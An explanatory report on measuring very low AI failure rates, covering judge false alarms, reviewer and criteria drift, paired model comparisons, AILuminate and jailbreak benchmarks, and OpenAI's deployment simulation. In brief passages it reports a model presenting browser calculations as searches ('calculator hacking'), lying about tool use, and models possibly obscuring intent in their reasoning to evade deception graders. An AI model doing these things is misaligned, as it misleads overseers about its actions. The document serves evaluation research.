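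HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, can give long answers higher scores because they have more chances to meet its criteria. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI started adjusting the scores for length and recalculated them for earlier models.

| Model | HealthBench score without the adjustment | With the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 50.8 | 49.6 |
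| GPT-5.2 Instant | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 51.4 |

Both columns give scores for the same answers. The adjustment moves first place from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant and removes the 2.9-point gap by which GPT-5.3 Instant trailed GPT-5.1 Instant. These scores measure quality rather than failure rates, but publishing both versions lets readers see how much of a difference comes from the scoring rule.

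### How people widen a category as it becomes rare

Human reviewers can change how they apply a standard even if nobody edits it. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed volunteers a series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. At first, blue and purple dots were equally common. Volunteers for whom blue dots then became rare began to call some purple dots blue, while those who kept seeing as many blue dots as before did not.

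The researchers found the same pattern with faces. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening. In a third task, closer to the work of reviewing AI outputs, volunteers read proposals for scientific studies. As unethical proposals became rare, the volunteers rejected more of the innocuous ones. In the experiments with dots, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned volunteers about it or paid them to be consistent.

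*When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals check identity documents, describes a possible explanation. People may treat the imbalance in their own answers as feedback, so after a long run of "not blue" answers they start to count more cases as blue.

This is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Which effect occurs seems to depend on whether people are told after each answer if it was right. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites earlier work by Lyu and colleagues in which this feedback changed the direction of the effect.

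A large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a similar difference. When targets were rare, volunteers became more reluctant to flag a lesion if they received feedback and slightly more willing if they didn't, though the second change was not statistically significant. Volunteers who had received feedback while targets were rare remained more reluctant in the next block of images. The study found no sign that expertise altered these effects, but its measure of expertise was crude.

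Reviewers of AI outputs rarely learn whether a verdict was right, since their verdicts are needed only when the answer isn't already known. They may therefore broaden their definition of failure as failures become rarer. But reviewers whose flags go to adjudication may hear when they are overruled, and that feedback could lead them to narrow it. The evidence doesn't show how strong either effect is when failures are as rare as one in a thousand.

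Either effect could distort the trend for a system that is improving. Suppose clear failures fall from 0.3% to 0.1% of outputs, while borderline cases stay at 2%. If reviewers start flagging 35% of borderline cases instead of 25%, the observed rate stays at 0.8% and hides the improvement. If they flag only 15%, the observed rate falls to 0.4%. It would have fallen to 0.6% under an unchanged standard, so the observed rate exaggerates the improvement.

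An automated judge that grades each output separately has no memory of earlier ones, so seeing few clear failures cannot directly shift its standard. But it can shift people's standards over months, and the judge's standard can then shift too if those people revise its instructions or reference labels.

### Criteria drift

People also revise their criteria while working out what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine industry practitioners building automated checks for a language model that had to pick out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. The practitioners chose written criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and saw how well the automated checks matched their marks.

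The practitioners changed their criteria as they marked more outputs, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required every entity the model extracted to be a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most were. An output with nine proper nouns and one common noun would fail the first version and pass the second.

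Another practitioner could not decide how to treat hashtags until they saw outputs that handled them differently. One practitioner twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Marking this way keeps a count comparable over time, but the count follows a rule the reviewer no longer believes in.

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they often discover those criteria by grading. Testers can do much of this discovery in a pilot round before the official count begins. One practitioner suggested that everyone first look at 20 or more examples. When failures are rare, testers have to add failures and borderline cases to these examples.

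A pilot may not be enough to settle the criteria. The sessions lasted little more than an hour, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the practitioners were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. The criteria could therefore shift again when the model changes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes in the criteria of subject experts, lay users and language models. It leaves open whether people were discovering better criteria or reacting to peculiarities of the outputs they saw.

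### Holding the standard still

Testers can give version numbers to the written standard and to the judge's whole setup, including any rule for combining repeated runs. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting template for automated judges, includes questions about whether developers changed the criteria after tuning the judge and how they decided when to stop. If the vendor offers fixed versions of a model, choosing one prevents an unexpected upgrade. Before moving to a new version, testers can run the old and new versions on the same outputs and record how the measured failure rate changes.

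Version numbers record only deliberate changes. To detect other changes, testers can keep a fixed set of outputs, called anchor items, and have them judged again at regular intervals. Since the outputs stay the same, any change in the verdicts comes from a change in the judging or from random variation in it.

Many of the anchors should be borderline cases. In the example system, 1,000 random outputs would include about 20 of them. If reviewers flagged 20% of borderline cases instead of 25%, the number flagged would fall by one. With 1,000 borderline anchors, it would fall by 50. MagicSchool's set of severe failures can't reveal such a shift because the team left borderline cases out. The anchors should also include many acceptable outputs, to reveal small increases in false alarms.

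Reviewers may remember the anchors, so testers should hide them among ordinary outputs and leave long gaps between repeats. They should also avoid tuning an automated judge on the anchors. The set will gradually become outdated as the system produces new kinds of output, so testers can add new anchors in batches while still using the old ones.

Known failures hidden in the review queue can show whether reviewers' sensitivity changes over time, as long as testers add them at a constant rate and leave them out of the failure count. They may also help stabilise reviewers' idea of a failure, because clear examples keep appearing even as the system improves. The laboratory experiments make this benefit plausible, but they did not test it on AI outputs. Telling reviewers how they did on these items could make them more or less willing to flag outputs.

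To check whether a system has improved since January, testers can shuffle stored outputs from January with new ones and have the same people judge them all. Reviewers should not see dates or model names. Their standard may have changed since January, but they apply the same one to both groups. They may still recognise the newer system by its style, and their expectations could then affect their verdicts.

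When the written standard changes, testers should re-label the older outputs under the new version. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who adjust a marking scheme and regrade as they see more students' work. If the new standard only narrows what counts as a failure, reviewers need to re-read only the outputs that failed the old one. If it broadens the definition, they also have to sample the outputs that passed, which leaves much more uncertainty. If re-labelling is impossible, the report should show a break in the series where the standard changed.

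### Splitting a change into two parts

Suppose a developer reports a failure rate of 0.60% in January and 0.40% in June. In June, reviewers also judge the saved January outputs again, mixed with the new ones. By the June standard, the January outputs have a failure rate of 0.50%.

The change can then be split as follows:

observed change = (June outputs, June judging − January outputs, June judging) + (January outputs, June judging − January outputs, January judging)

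The first bracket is the change due to the system, 0.40% − 0.50%, or −0.10 percentage points. The second is the change due to judging, 0.50% − 0.60%, also −0.10 percentage points. Half of the reported improvement therefore came from more lenient judging.

The split depends slightly on which standard the tester holds fixed. If the January judge was automated and the developer saved it, it can also grade the June outputs. Suppose their failure rate under that judge is 0.48%.

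| | January judging | June judging |
|---|---|---|
| January outputs | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| June outputs | 0.48% | 0.40% |

Under the January standard, the system part is −0.12 points and the judging part is −0.08. The two standards split the change differently because a more lenient judge removes more flags when there are more borderline outputs. In this example, the failure rate falls by a fifth under either standard, whereas the developer reported a fall of a third. Human reviewers usually can't go back to judging as they did in January, so only the right-hand column will be available for a fair comparison.

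Both parts of the fall, the one due to the system and the one due to judging, have sampling error. With 100,000 outputs from each month, the June reviewers find 500 failures in the January outputs and 400 in the June outputs. The 95% interval for the system part is a fall of about 0.04 to 0.16 percentage points. The estimate of the judging part is more precise because it compares verdicts on the same outputs. If the June reviewers dropped 150 of the January flags and added 50, the interval for that part is a fall of about 0.07 to 0.13 points.

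The system part still includes any change in what users asked. A tester can remove that too by running the old and new versions of the system on the same questions.

### When the standard was wrong

A fixed standard keeps failure rates comparable over time, but it may measure the wrong thing. If a rule misses real dangers, such as painkiller doses that are unsafe only for children, the developer should correct it, even though this will raise the measured failure rate of a system that has not become worse.

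Shankar and colleagues question whether evaluation criteria can ever be fully settled. They compare evaluators to judges in court, who keep refining their reasoning as new cases arrive. This is a strong argument against treating the first version of a standard as final. But a tester can compare two rates without a final standard, as long as they apply the same version to both sets of outputs.

A revision is easier to defend if it is based on what people need from the system. The original proper-noun rule was too strict if the application using the extracted names still works with an occasional common noun. But if the practitioners relaxed the rule because the model kept breaking it, they lowered the standard to suit the model. The researchers describe participants reinterpreting criteria to fit the model's behaviour, which suggests that at least some of the changes lowered the standard in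 this way.

Developers benefit when a revision lowers the reported rate, so they should agree on the new wording before calculating its effect on the current system. Rohlfs and colleagues had a related safeguard at MagicSchool, where the team could reject instructions that produced good numbers but no longer described the failure in a way that product and safety staff would defend. Testers should also try the new wording on fresh outputs, because a rule written around a few memorable cases may work badly on others.

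Some corrections can't wait for the next planned version. If reviewers discover that the standard accepts dangerous answers, the developer should start blocking those answers immediately. Testers can keep applying the old standard alongside the new one for a while so they can compare the rate before and after the change.

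## Comparing models when the absolute rate is out of reach

Two sets of outputs can be compared fairly under an imperfect standard, as long as the standard is the same for both. Using the same judge to grade two models also removes some of the effect of the judge's mistakes. Its false alarms cancel in the difference between the two measured failure rates if it errs equally often on both models, but they don't cancel in the ratio. When they do cancel, a developer who can't measure either model's failure rate may still be able to show which model fails less often.

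### The ratio shrinks

Suppose model A fails on 0.4% of outputs and model B on 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs. The observed failure rates are then 1.36% and 1.09%. A developer who replaced A with B would report about 20% fewer failures, although the true reduction is 75%.

The difference holds up much better. Subtracting one observed rate from the other removes the false-alarm rate that both start from and leaves

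observed difference = (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × true difference

Here that is 0.89 × 0.30, or 0.27 percentage points. The table gives results for judges with the same sensitivity but different false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Observed rate, model A | Observed rate, model B | Ratio | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.37% | 0.10% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 0.46% | 0.19% | 2.4 | 0.27 |
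| 1% | 1.36% | 1.09% | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| 3% | 3.35% | 3.09% | 1.08 | 0.26 |

A tester needs only a rough idea of the judge's quality to turn the observed difference into the true one. Using a multiplier of 0.80 instead of 0.89 would change the estimated difference from 0.30 points to 0.33. Recovering the ratio is much harder, because the tester first has to subtract the false-alarm rate from both observed rates. With the correct false-alarm rate of 1%, the ratio is 4. An estimate of 0.9% gives a ratio of 2.4, and an estimate of 1.05% gives 7.8.

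False alarms still make the difference harder to detect, because they add random variation to both counts. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between these two models, a tester needs about 27,000 outputs from each, compared with about 4,300 with a perfect judge.

### When the judge errs more on one model

The cancellation depends on the judge having the same error rates on both models. Epidemiologists have studied error rates that differ between groups since the 1950s, under the name differential misclassification. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies their work to automated judges and examines whether a judge's errors preserve, inflate or reverse a particular comparison. This depends on how the errors differ between the two models, which the judge's overall accuracy does not show.

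In every row of the next table, the true failure rates are still 0.4% and 0.1%, and the judge's false-alarm rate averages 1% across the two models.

| False-alarm rate on A | False-alarm rate on B | Observed rate, A | Observed rate, B | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.36% | 1.09% | Preserved |
| 0.87% | 1.13% | 1.23% | 1.22% | Hidden |
| 0.50% | 1.50% | 0.86% | 1.59% | Reversed |
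| 1.50% | 0.50% | 1.85% | 0.59% | Inflated fourfold |

A gap of about a quarter of a percentage point between the two false-alarm rates is enough to hide that one model fails four times as often as the other.

Differences in how models refuse could easily produce such a gap. In an earlier example, a judge's false-alarm rate rose from 0.31% to 0.61% when a model began to explain its refusals. If this judge catches 90% of failures, and A refuses bluntly while B explains its refusals, the measured failure rates would be 0.67% for A and 0.70% for B, so the safer model would look slightly worse.

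Answer length can have the same effect. If each paragraph of an acceptable answer has a 0.2% chance of causing a false alarm, the false-alarm rate is about 1% for a model that writes five paragraphs and 2% for one that writes ten. That gap is more than three times the true difference between A and B.

Gaps in a judge's own knowledge can also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. Both errors narrow the measured gap between a weak model and a strong one. The researchers recommend measuring the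 judge's error rates separately for every pairing of judge and model.

A judge can appear biased towards a model because of the types of error that model makes. In Ghafouri's clinical test, judges seemed to favour runs by models from their own family, but the effect disappeared once the analysis allowed for the type of error in each run. Comparisons between models can still be wrong without family bias, because those judges caught wrong-patient errors about twice as often as misreported values. If two agents fail equally often, one by choosing the wrong patient and the other by misreporting values, the second will appear to fail about half as often.

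Fiedler concludes that comparing models is more fragile than estimating the failure rate of one, because the judge's measured error rates may fit one model better than the other. Lee and colleagues warn that some apparent advances may be artefacts of the evaluation. To check whether the judge's false-alarm rate differs between two models, a tester needs about 76,000 acceptable outputs from each to measure the difference to within 0.1 percentage points when both rates are near 1%. Reviewers could instead read the roughly 760 flagged outputs in each set and compare the real failures directly.

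### Giving both models the same prompts

In a paired design, both models answer the same prompts and the judge labels both answers. This removes differences in what users asked. It also reduces sampling error, because a prompt that sets off a false alarm for one model will often do so for the other.

Suppose A and B each answer 100,000 prompts, and the judge's false-alarm rate is 1% for both.

| | B flagged | B accepted | Total |
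|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 660 | 696 | 1,356 |
| A accepted | 429 | 98,215 | 98,644 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The difference in observed rates comes entirely from the 1,125 pairs in which the two answers got different verdicts, and equals (696 − 429) / 100,000, or 0.27 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.33 points. With separate prompts for each model, it would run from 0.17 to 0.36, and the tester would need more than twice as many prompts to get an interval as narrow as the paired one.

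Pairing does not correct for a judge that raises more false alarms on one model, because the extra flags end up in the pairs with differing verdicts, which determine the estimated difference. Adjudication can remove these false alarms. Reviewers read the flagged answer in each of those 1,125 pairs without knowing which model wrote it. If they confirm 300 of A's 696 flags and 30 of B's 429, the difference becomes 270 failures, or 0.27 points, with an interval from about 0.23 to 0.31. This figure no longer depends on the judge's false-alarm rate for either model, and reviewers have read fewer than half of the 2,445 flagged answers.

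The confirmed counts of 300 and 30 can overstate how much more often A fails than B, because they leave out prompts on which both models fail. Those prompts are among the 660 pairs that nobody read. If 60 of those pairs contain two real failures, the full counts of confirmed failures are 360 and 90, and the correct ratio is 4, not 10. A tester who wants the ratio therefore has to check the pairs with two flags as well.

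The models may also differ on some of those pairs. On a question about poisons, A might give dangerous instructions while B refuses and explains why, and the judge might flag both answers. If 50 of the 660 pairs are like this, reviewers who skip them will find a difference of 220 failures instead of 270. Reviewers can estimate how common the problem is by reading a random sample of the pairs with two flags. They also need to sample the pairs with no flags if the judge might miss more of one model's failures than the other's.

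Some testers show the judge both answers and ask which is better. This works poorly for rare failures, although Fiedler calls it the natural choice when comparison is the main goal. In this example, at least 99.5% of pairs contain two acceptable answers, so the judge's preferences would mostly reflect style and helpfulness.

### Relative grades in AILuminate

The AILuminate benchmark uses comparison to deal with an error-prone judge. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, built it to grade how well chatbots resist prompts that invite harmful answers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. According to MLCommons, the official English test has 12,000 private prompts, and developers can practise on another 12,000.

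The judge consists of several language models that together decide whether each response violates the benchmark's written standard. To train them, MLCommons had two companies label a sample of responses. Three people rated each response, and the majority verdict became its label. The team chose the rule for combining the models' verdicts mainly to miss as few violations as possible and to give repeatable results. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the judge therefore has a high false-alarm rate and probably overcounts violations.

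That choice works well for finding rare violations but poorly for measuring how rare they are. Ghosh and colleagues report that the judge's errors were the largest source of error they observed. They argue that the grading scheme substantially reduces the effect of these errors, because most grades depend on how a system compares with a reference graded by the same judge. The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring small open models. A system gets "Very Good" if its observed violation rate is at most half the reference's, "Good" if it is 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's, "Fair" if it is up to three times, and "Poor" if it is higher.

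This argument relies on a ratio, which shared false alarms distort. Suppose the reference truly fails on 1% of prompts and the judge has the 90% sensitivity and 1% false alarm rate used above. The reference's observed failure rate is then 1.89%.

| True failure rate | Grade from the true rate | Observed rate | Ratio to the reference | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Excellent | 1.00% | 0.53 | Good |
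| 0.4% | Very Good | 1.36% | 0.72 | Good |
| 1% | Good | 1.89% | 1.00 | Good |
| 2% | Fair | 2.78% | 1.47 | Good |
| 4% | Poor | 4.56% | 2.41 | Fair |

Relative grading keeps false alarms from giving every system a bad grade, and it preserves the order of the observed rates. But it moves systems towards "Good" from both higher and lower grades, so a flawless system and one that fails twice as often as the reference get the same grade.

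The real benchmark probably distorts grades somewhat less than this example. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a page of results for French, lists one system graded "Very Good" and two graded "Good". A system can reach "Very Good" only if its false alarm rate is at most half of the reference's observed rate. The system graded "Very Good" was a Mistral model with a filter on its outputs. If the filter replaces doubtful answers with a short refusal, it may also remove harmless answers that the judge would have flagged, which would give the system an advantage that the reference lacks.

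The comparison does not help with the top grade, "Excellent", which requires an observed rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 flagged responses out of 12,000. By the rule of three, 12,000 prompts are more than enough to support a claim of 0.1% if the labels are right. But a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 120 responses from a flawless system. The benchmark also grades each hazard separately, with about 1,000 prompts per hazard, so two false alarms on a hazard are enough to lose the top grade for it.

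An appendix to the paper lists ways the benchmark could mislead users. One is that the judge may make more errors on some systems than on others, which relative grading cannot correct. Another is a high false-alarm rate. The team did not adopt the remedy of having people check every flagged response. Instead, they wrote that the judge reliably achieves a low false-alarm rate, which contradicts the main text, where the rate is described as high.

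### Error rates in later versions

MLCommons has since extended AILuminate to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak benchmark compares each system's share of safe answers to a set of harmful requests in plain form with its share when the same requests are disguised. MLCommons calls the drop the resilience gap.

For the draft version 0.5, MLCommons reported a miss rate of 17.1% and a false-alarm rate of 29.7%, which it described as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". It planned to lower both for version 1.0. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reported a miss rate of 16.4% and a false-alarm rate of 37.9%. The two versions tested their judges on different material, so the judge may not have become worse, but the planned reduction in false alarms did not appear.

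The new error rates can't apply to the benchmark's own results. A judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses, and catches a larger share of unsafe ones, would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses. The eight systems' measured unsafe rates averaged only 11.08% on plain requests and 18.65% under attack. Putting the second figure into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true rate of about −42%. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark's responses than on the 859 responses used to calibrate it. Those 859 came from only 15 original requests, and one person labelled most of them.

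If the published error rates did apply, relative grades would be almost meaningless. A system that failed on every prompt would have an observed failure rate of 83.6%, which is at most 2.2 times the observed rate of any reference system, so no system could be graded "Poor", which requires a ratio of 3.

The resilience gap is a difference, so shared false alarms cancel, but the judge may err at different rates on plain and disguised requests. Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge, particularly when they are encoded or written as stories. Suppose the judge's miss rate is 16.4% for both kinds of request, but its false-alarm rate is 5% on plain requests and 10% on disguised ones. The true unsafe rates would then be about 7.7% and 11.8%, a gap of 4 points instead of the reported 7.6.

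Three of the larger systems appeared safer under attack than on plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to decode harmful answers. The results do not show which explanation is right. The team dropped one attack from the analysis after finding a limitation in the judge.

Maple and colleagues defend relative grading more cautiously than the paper on version 1.0 of the safety benchmark did. They still consider the judge stable enough for relative grading, but they expect this method to compensate only for errors common to all systems, not those that vary with response length and format. They plan a larger calibration set with adjudicated labels and recommend drawing it from more systems.

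### Forecasting changes with Deployment Simulation

OpenAI compares models on real conversations instead of test prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method called Deployment Simulation. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users.
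2. Delete the current model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement.
3. Have automated graders check each new reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and use the share they flag as a forecast.
4. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tracked 20 categories, including sexual content, unsafe help with self-harm, and lying about the use of tools. It used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The observed rates after GPT-5.4's release ranged from about 0.002% to 0.32%.

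The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the graders flagged 10 replies in 100,000 after release, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

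In the best-known result, which covers disallowed content, the simulation correctly forecast the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the observed rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in 7 (54%). With so few cases, the 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from about 64% to almost 100%. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases with changes this large.

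Before release, nobody knows which rates will change 1.5-fold, so a developer deciding whether to trust a new forecast should look at the result for all 27 cases of disallowed content, whatever the size of the change. The simulation got 20 right (74%) and the usual test got 16 (59%). For GPT-5.4, the team also compared the simulation with a forecast that each rate would stay the same. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, because many rates hardly moved. It did better where rates moved a lot, and was closer in 8 of the 11 categories with changes of at least 1.5-fold.

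Replaying conversations also allows a paired comparison, because two models can answer the same messages. Both sets of replies should come from the simulation. If a new model's simulated replies were compared with the old model's original ones, the effects of the simulation would be mistaken for a difference between the models. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again, the graders flagged some behaviours at quite different rates from those in real use, because the simulated tools and settings did not fully match the real ones. This mismatch caused most of the largest forecasting errors.

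### What the unchanged graders leave untested

The check after release can reveal that the sampled conversations were unrepresentative or that the simulated tools behaved unrealistically, as the calculator error did. It doesn't test whether the graders are right, because the same GPT-5 graders produced both the forecast and the figure used to check it. Williams and colleagues reused the graders from OpenAI's earlier system cards and write that they were "validated but may be imperfect". Their paper gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for any category.

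The observed rates limit how high the false-alarm rate can be. In real GPT-5.4 conversations, the self-harm grader flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000, so its false-alarm rate there was probably no higher than about 0.004%. That is far lower than the rate for most judges tested in published studies, but false alarms at that rate could still account for every reply the grader flagged.

False alarms can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 4 replies per 100,000 after release but only 1 per 100,000 in the simulation, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of four. If the grader catches 90% of cases and raises 10 false alarms per 100,000 replies, it will flag 13.6 per 100,000 after release and 10.9 in the simulation, and the forecast will appear to be wrong by a factor of only 1.25. False alarms shrink the ratio between models A and B in the same way,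 at rates a hundred times higher.

Forecasts of direction have a different weakness, which is that the same grading error can affect both the forecast and the later check. If a new model explains its refusals at greater length and the grader wrongly flags more of them, the measured failure rate will rise both in the simulation and after release, and the forecast will count as correct even though the model has not become less safe. Missed failures can instead make a model look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and that future models may learn to obscure their intent. If a model did so, the graders would find less deception both before and after release, even if its actual rate had not changed.

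OpenAI has since included some of these forecasts in its system card for GPT-5.6, so the graders' accuracy now affects published safety claims. In the rarest categories, reviewers could check every flag for false alarms, because a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 comes to only about 26 flags in 700,000 replies.

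## Reporting a very low failure rate and assessing someone else's

Readers of a system card usually can't check its flags, so they can work out the noise floor only if the developer publishes the counts behind the rate and its evidence about the judge's errors. The table lists what they need, with example values for an invented pharmacy chatbot. Its developer used the two-stage design, in which people re-check flagged outputs and a random sample of unflagged ones.

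| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Share of replies in the consumer app that failed the standard in October |
| Written standard | Version 3: a reply fails if following it could cause an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction |
| Sample | 200,000 replies, drawn at random from the month's traffic |
| Judge | Named model at a fixed version, instructions version 7, one run per reply |
| Raw count | 1,000 flagged (0.50%) |
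| Reference labels | From pharmacists, for all 1,000 flagged replies and 10,000 random unflagged ones |
| Adjudication rule | Two pharmacists each answer "failure", "unclear" or "acceptable", and a third decides when they differ |
| Reviewers' agreement | Both of the first two answered "failure" on 100 replies, and only one did on another 55 |
| Flagged replies | 120 failures, 180 unclear, 700 acceptable |
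| Unflagged replies read | 1 failure, 20 unclear, 9,979 acceptable |
| Judge's sensitivity | 86% (95% interval about 52% to almost 100%) |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 0.35% (0.33% to 0.38%) |
| Borderline share | 0.29% of replies |
| Lower rate, clear failures only | 0.07%, with a sampling range of 0.05% to 0.13% |
| Upper rate, unclear replies included | 0.36%, with a sampling range of 0.26% to 0.49% |
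| Allowance for reviewers' errors | Widens the range for the lower rate to 0.045% to 0.14% |

The pharmacists read about one in 20 of the unflagged replies, so the one failure they found there represents about 20. Adding these to the 120 confirmed flags gives 140 failures, or 0.07% of replies. Most of the sampling uncertainty comes from that one unflagged failure. The 95% interval for failures among the flagged replies runs from about 99 to 143, but the interval for missed failures runs from about 1 to 111. The range in the table adds the ends of the two intervals, so it is slightly wider than necessary.

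The allowance for reviewers' errors comes from test items hidden in the pharmacists' queue. The pharmacists wrongly failed 2 of 500 decoys, which is consistent with an error rate as high as 1.4%. At that rate, about 10 of the 120 confirmed flags would be mistakes. They also caught 95 of 100 known failures, which is consistent with catching as few as 89%. The true number of failures could therefore be higher than they found. Listing this allowance separately lets the developer see what to improve. Here, reading more unflagged replies would narrow the range much more than training the pharmacists.

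The chatbot's failure rate is clearly above zero, because the pharmacists confirmed 120 flags and their mistakes could explain only about 10 of them. A fair one-sentence summary is that 0.07% (0.045% to 0.14%) of replies clearly failed the standard, or 0.36% if unclear replies count as failures.

### When "not distinguishable from zero" is the right result

Suppose the developer had skipped the pharmacists' review and relied on an older calibration set, in which the judge flagged 8 of 2,000 acceptable replies. That gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.17% to 0.79%. The observed rate of 0.50% falls inside this interval, so false alarms could account for every flag.

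When a corrected failure rate can't be distinguished from zero, the developer should say so and give an upper limit. If the false-alarm rate is 0.17% and the judge catches 86% of failures, the true rate is about 0.4%, so the developer should report a range from zero to about 0.4%. It would be wrong to report 0%, or to report the corrected estimate of 0.12% without its range.

Such a result can still be enough to decide whether to release the chatbot. If the developer's limit for release is 0.5%, the chatbot passes, because the top of the range is below that. If the limit is 0.1%, the developer can't tell from this test whether the chatbot is safe enough, and needs better evidence about the judge.

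The phrase no longer applies once people have confirmed a real failure. If the pharmacists agree that one reply recommended a lethal dose, the failure rate is above zero, no matter how many other replies were flagged by mistake. The developer may still be unable to say how far above zero it is.

If a developer doesn't publish the judge's false-alarm rate, outsiders can't calculate the floor. The published failure rate may still be accurate, and the developer may have checked the judge carefully without publishing the results. Readers should treat the judge's error rate as unknown and look for conclusions that hold across its plausible range.

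### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent in their conversations, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially as its definitions and methods improved. It said it had to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases. It did not report the detector's error rates, the number of messages it examined, or whether people had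 confirmed the flags.

If the figures are uncorrected flag counts, the false-alarm rate for psychosis or mania can't be much above 0.01% of messages, but false alarms could still make up anywhere from none to all of the flagged messages.

The share of users is even more sensitive to false alarms than the share of messages, because real cases tend to cluster in a few users while false alarms can be spread over many. Suppose 100,000 users send 20 messages each in a week. At the published rates for psychosis or mania, OpenAI would count 200 messages and 70 users. All 70 users might really show such signs, in about three messages each. Or 10 users might account for 140 of the messages, while the other 60 messages are false alarms from 60 different people. Then 70% of the flagged messages would be real, but only 14% of the flagged users would be. OpenAI did not explain how it got from messages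 to users, so either case could be close to the truth.

*Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), excerpted from a STAT article by Information for Practice, applies the percentages to about 800 million weekly users and concludes that, even if the figures are imprecise, hundreds of thousands of people in serious psychological distress use a chatbot. The percentages correspond to about 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. If only 14% of these users were flagged correctly, the numbers would fall to about 80,000 and 170,000, though including users the detector missed would raise them.

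The conclusion is still plausible, because psychological distress is common in any population of 800 million. But OpenAI's figures add little independent support for a particular number, and a "possible sign" in a message isn't enough to diagnose someone.

OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They were not judging whether users showed signs of distress, so this figure does not measure the accuracy of the estimates above. But it shows how much a failure rate for ChatGPT's replies depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Two clinicians who agree at that rate disagree on 23% to 29% of replies, so counting a reply as a failure when either objects, instead of only when both do, raises the failure rate by 23 to 29 percentage points.

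The claim that newer models responded better is much easier to support. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, OpenAI's automated tests rated 92% of the new GPT-5 model's replies as compliant, compared with 27% for the previous version. Judging errors alone could explain this gap only if the grader treated the two versions' replies very differently. Clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o across the three areas.

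The size of the improvement in real use is less certain. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standard became 65% to 80% rarer in real conversations. It used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may partly have learned what the graders reward. The clinicians' ratings are a separate check, but they were based on a comparison with an older model, so their percentages can't confirm the 65% to 80%.

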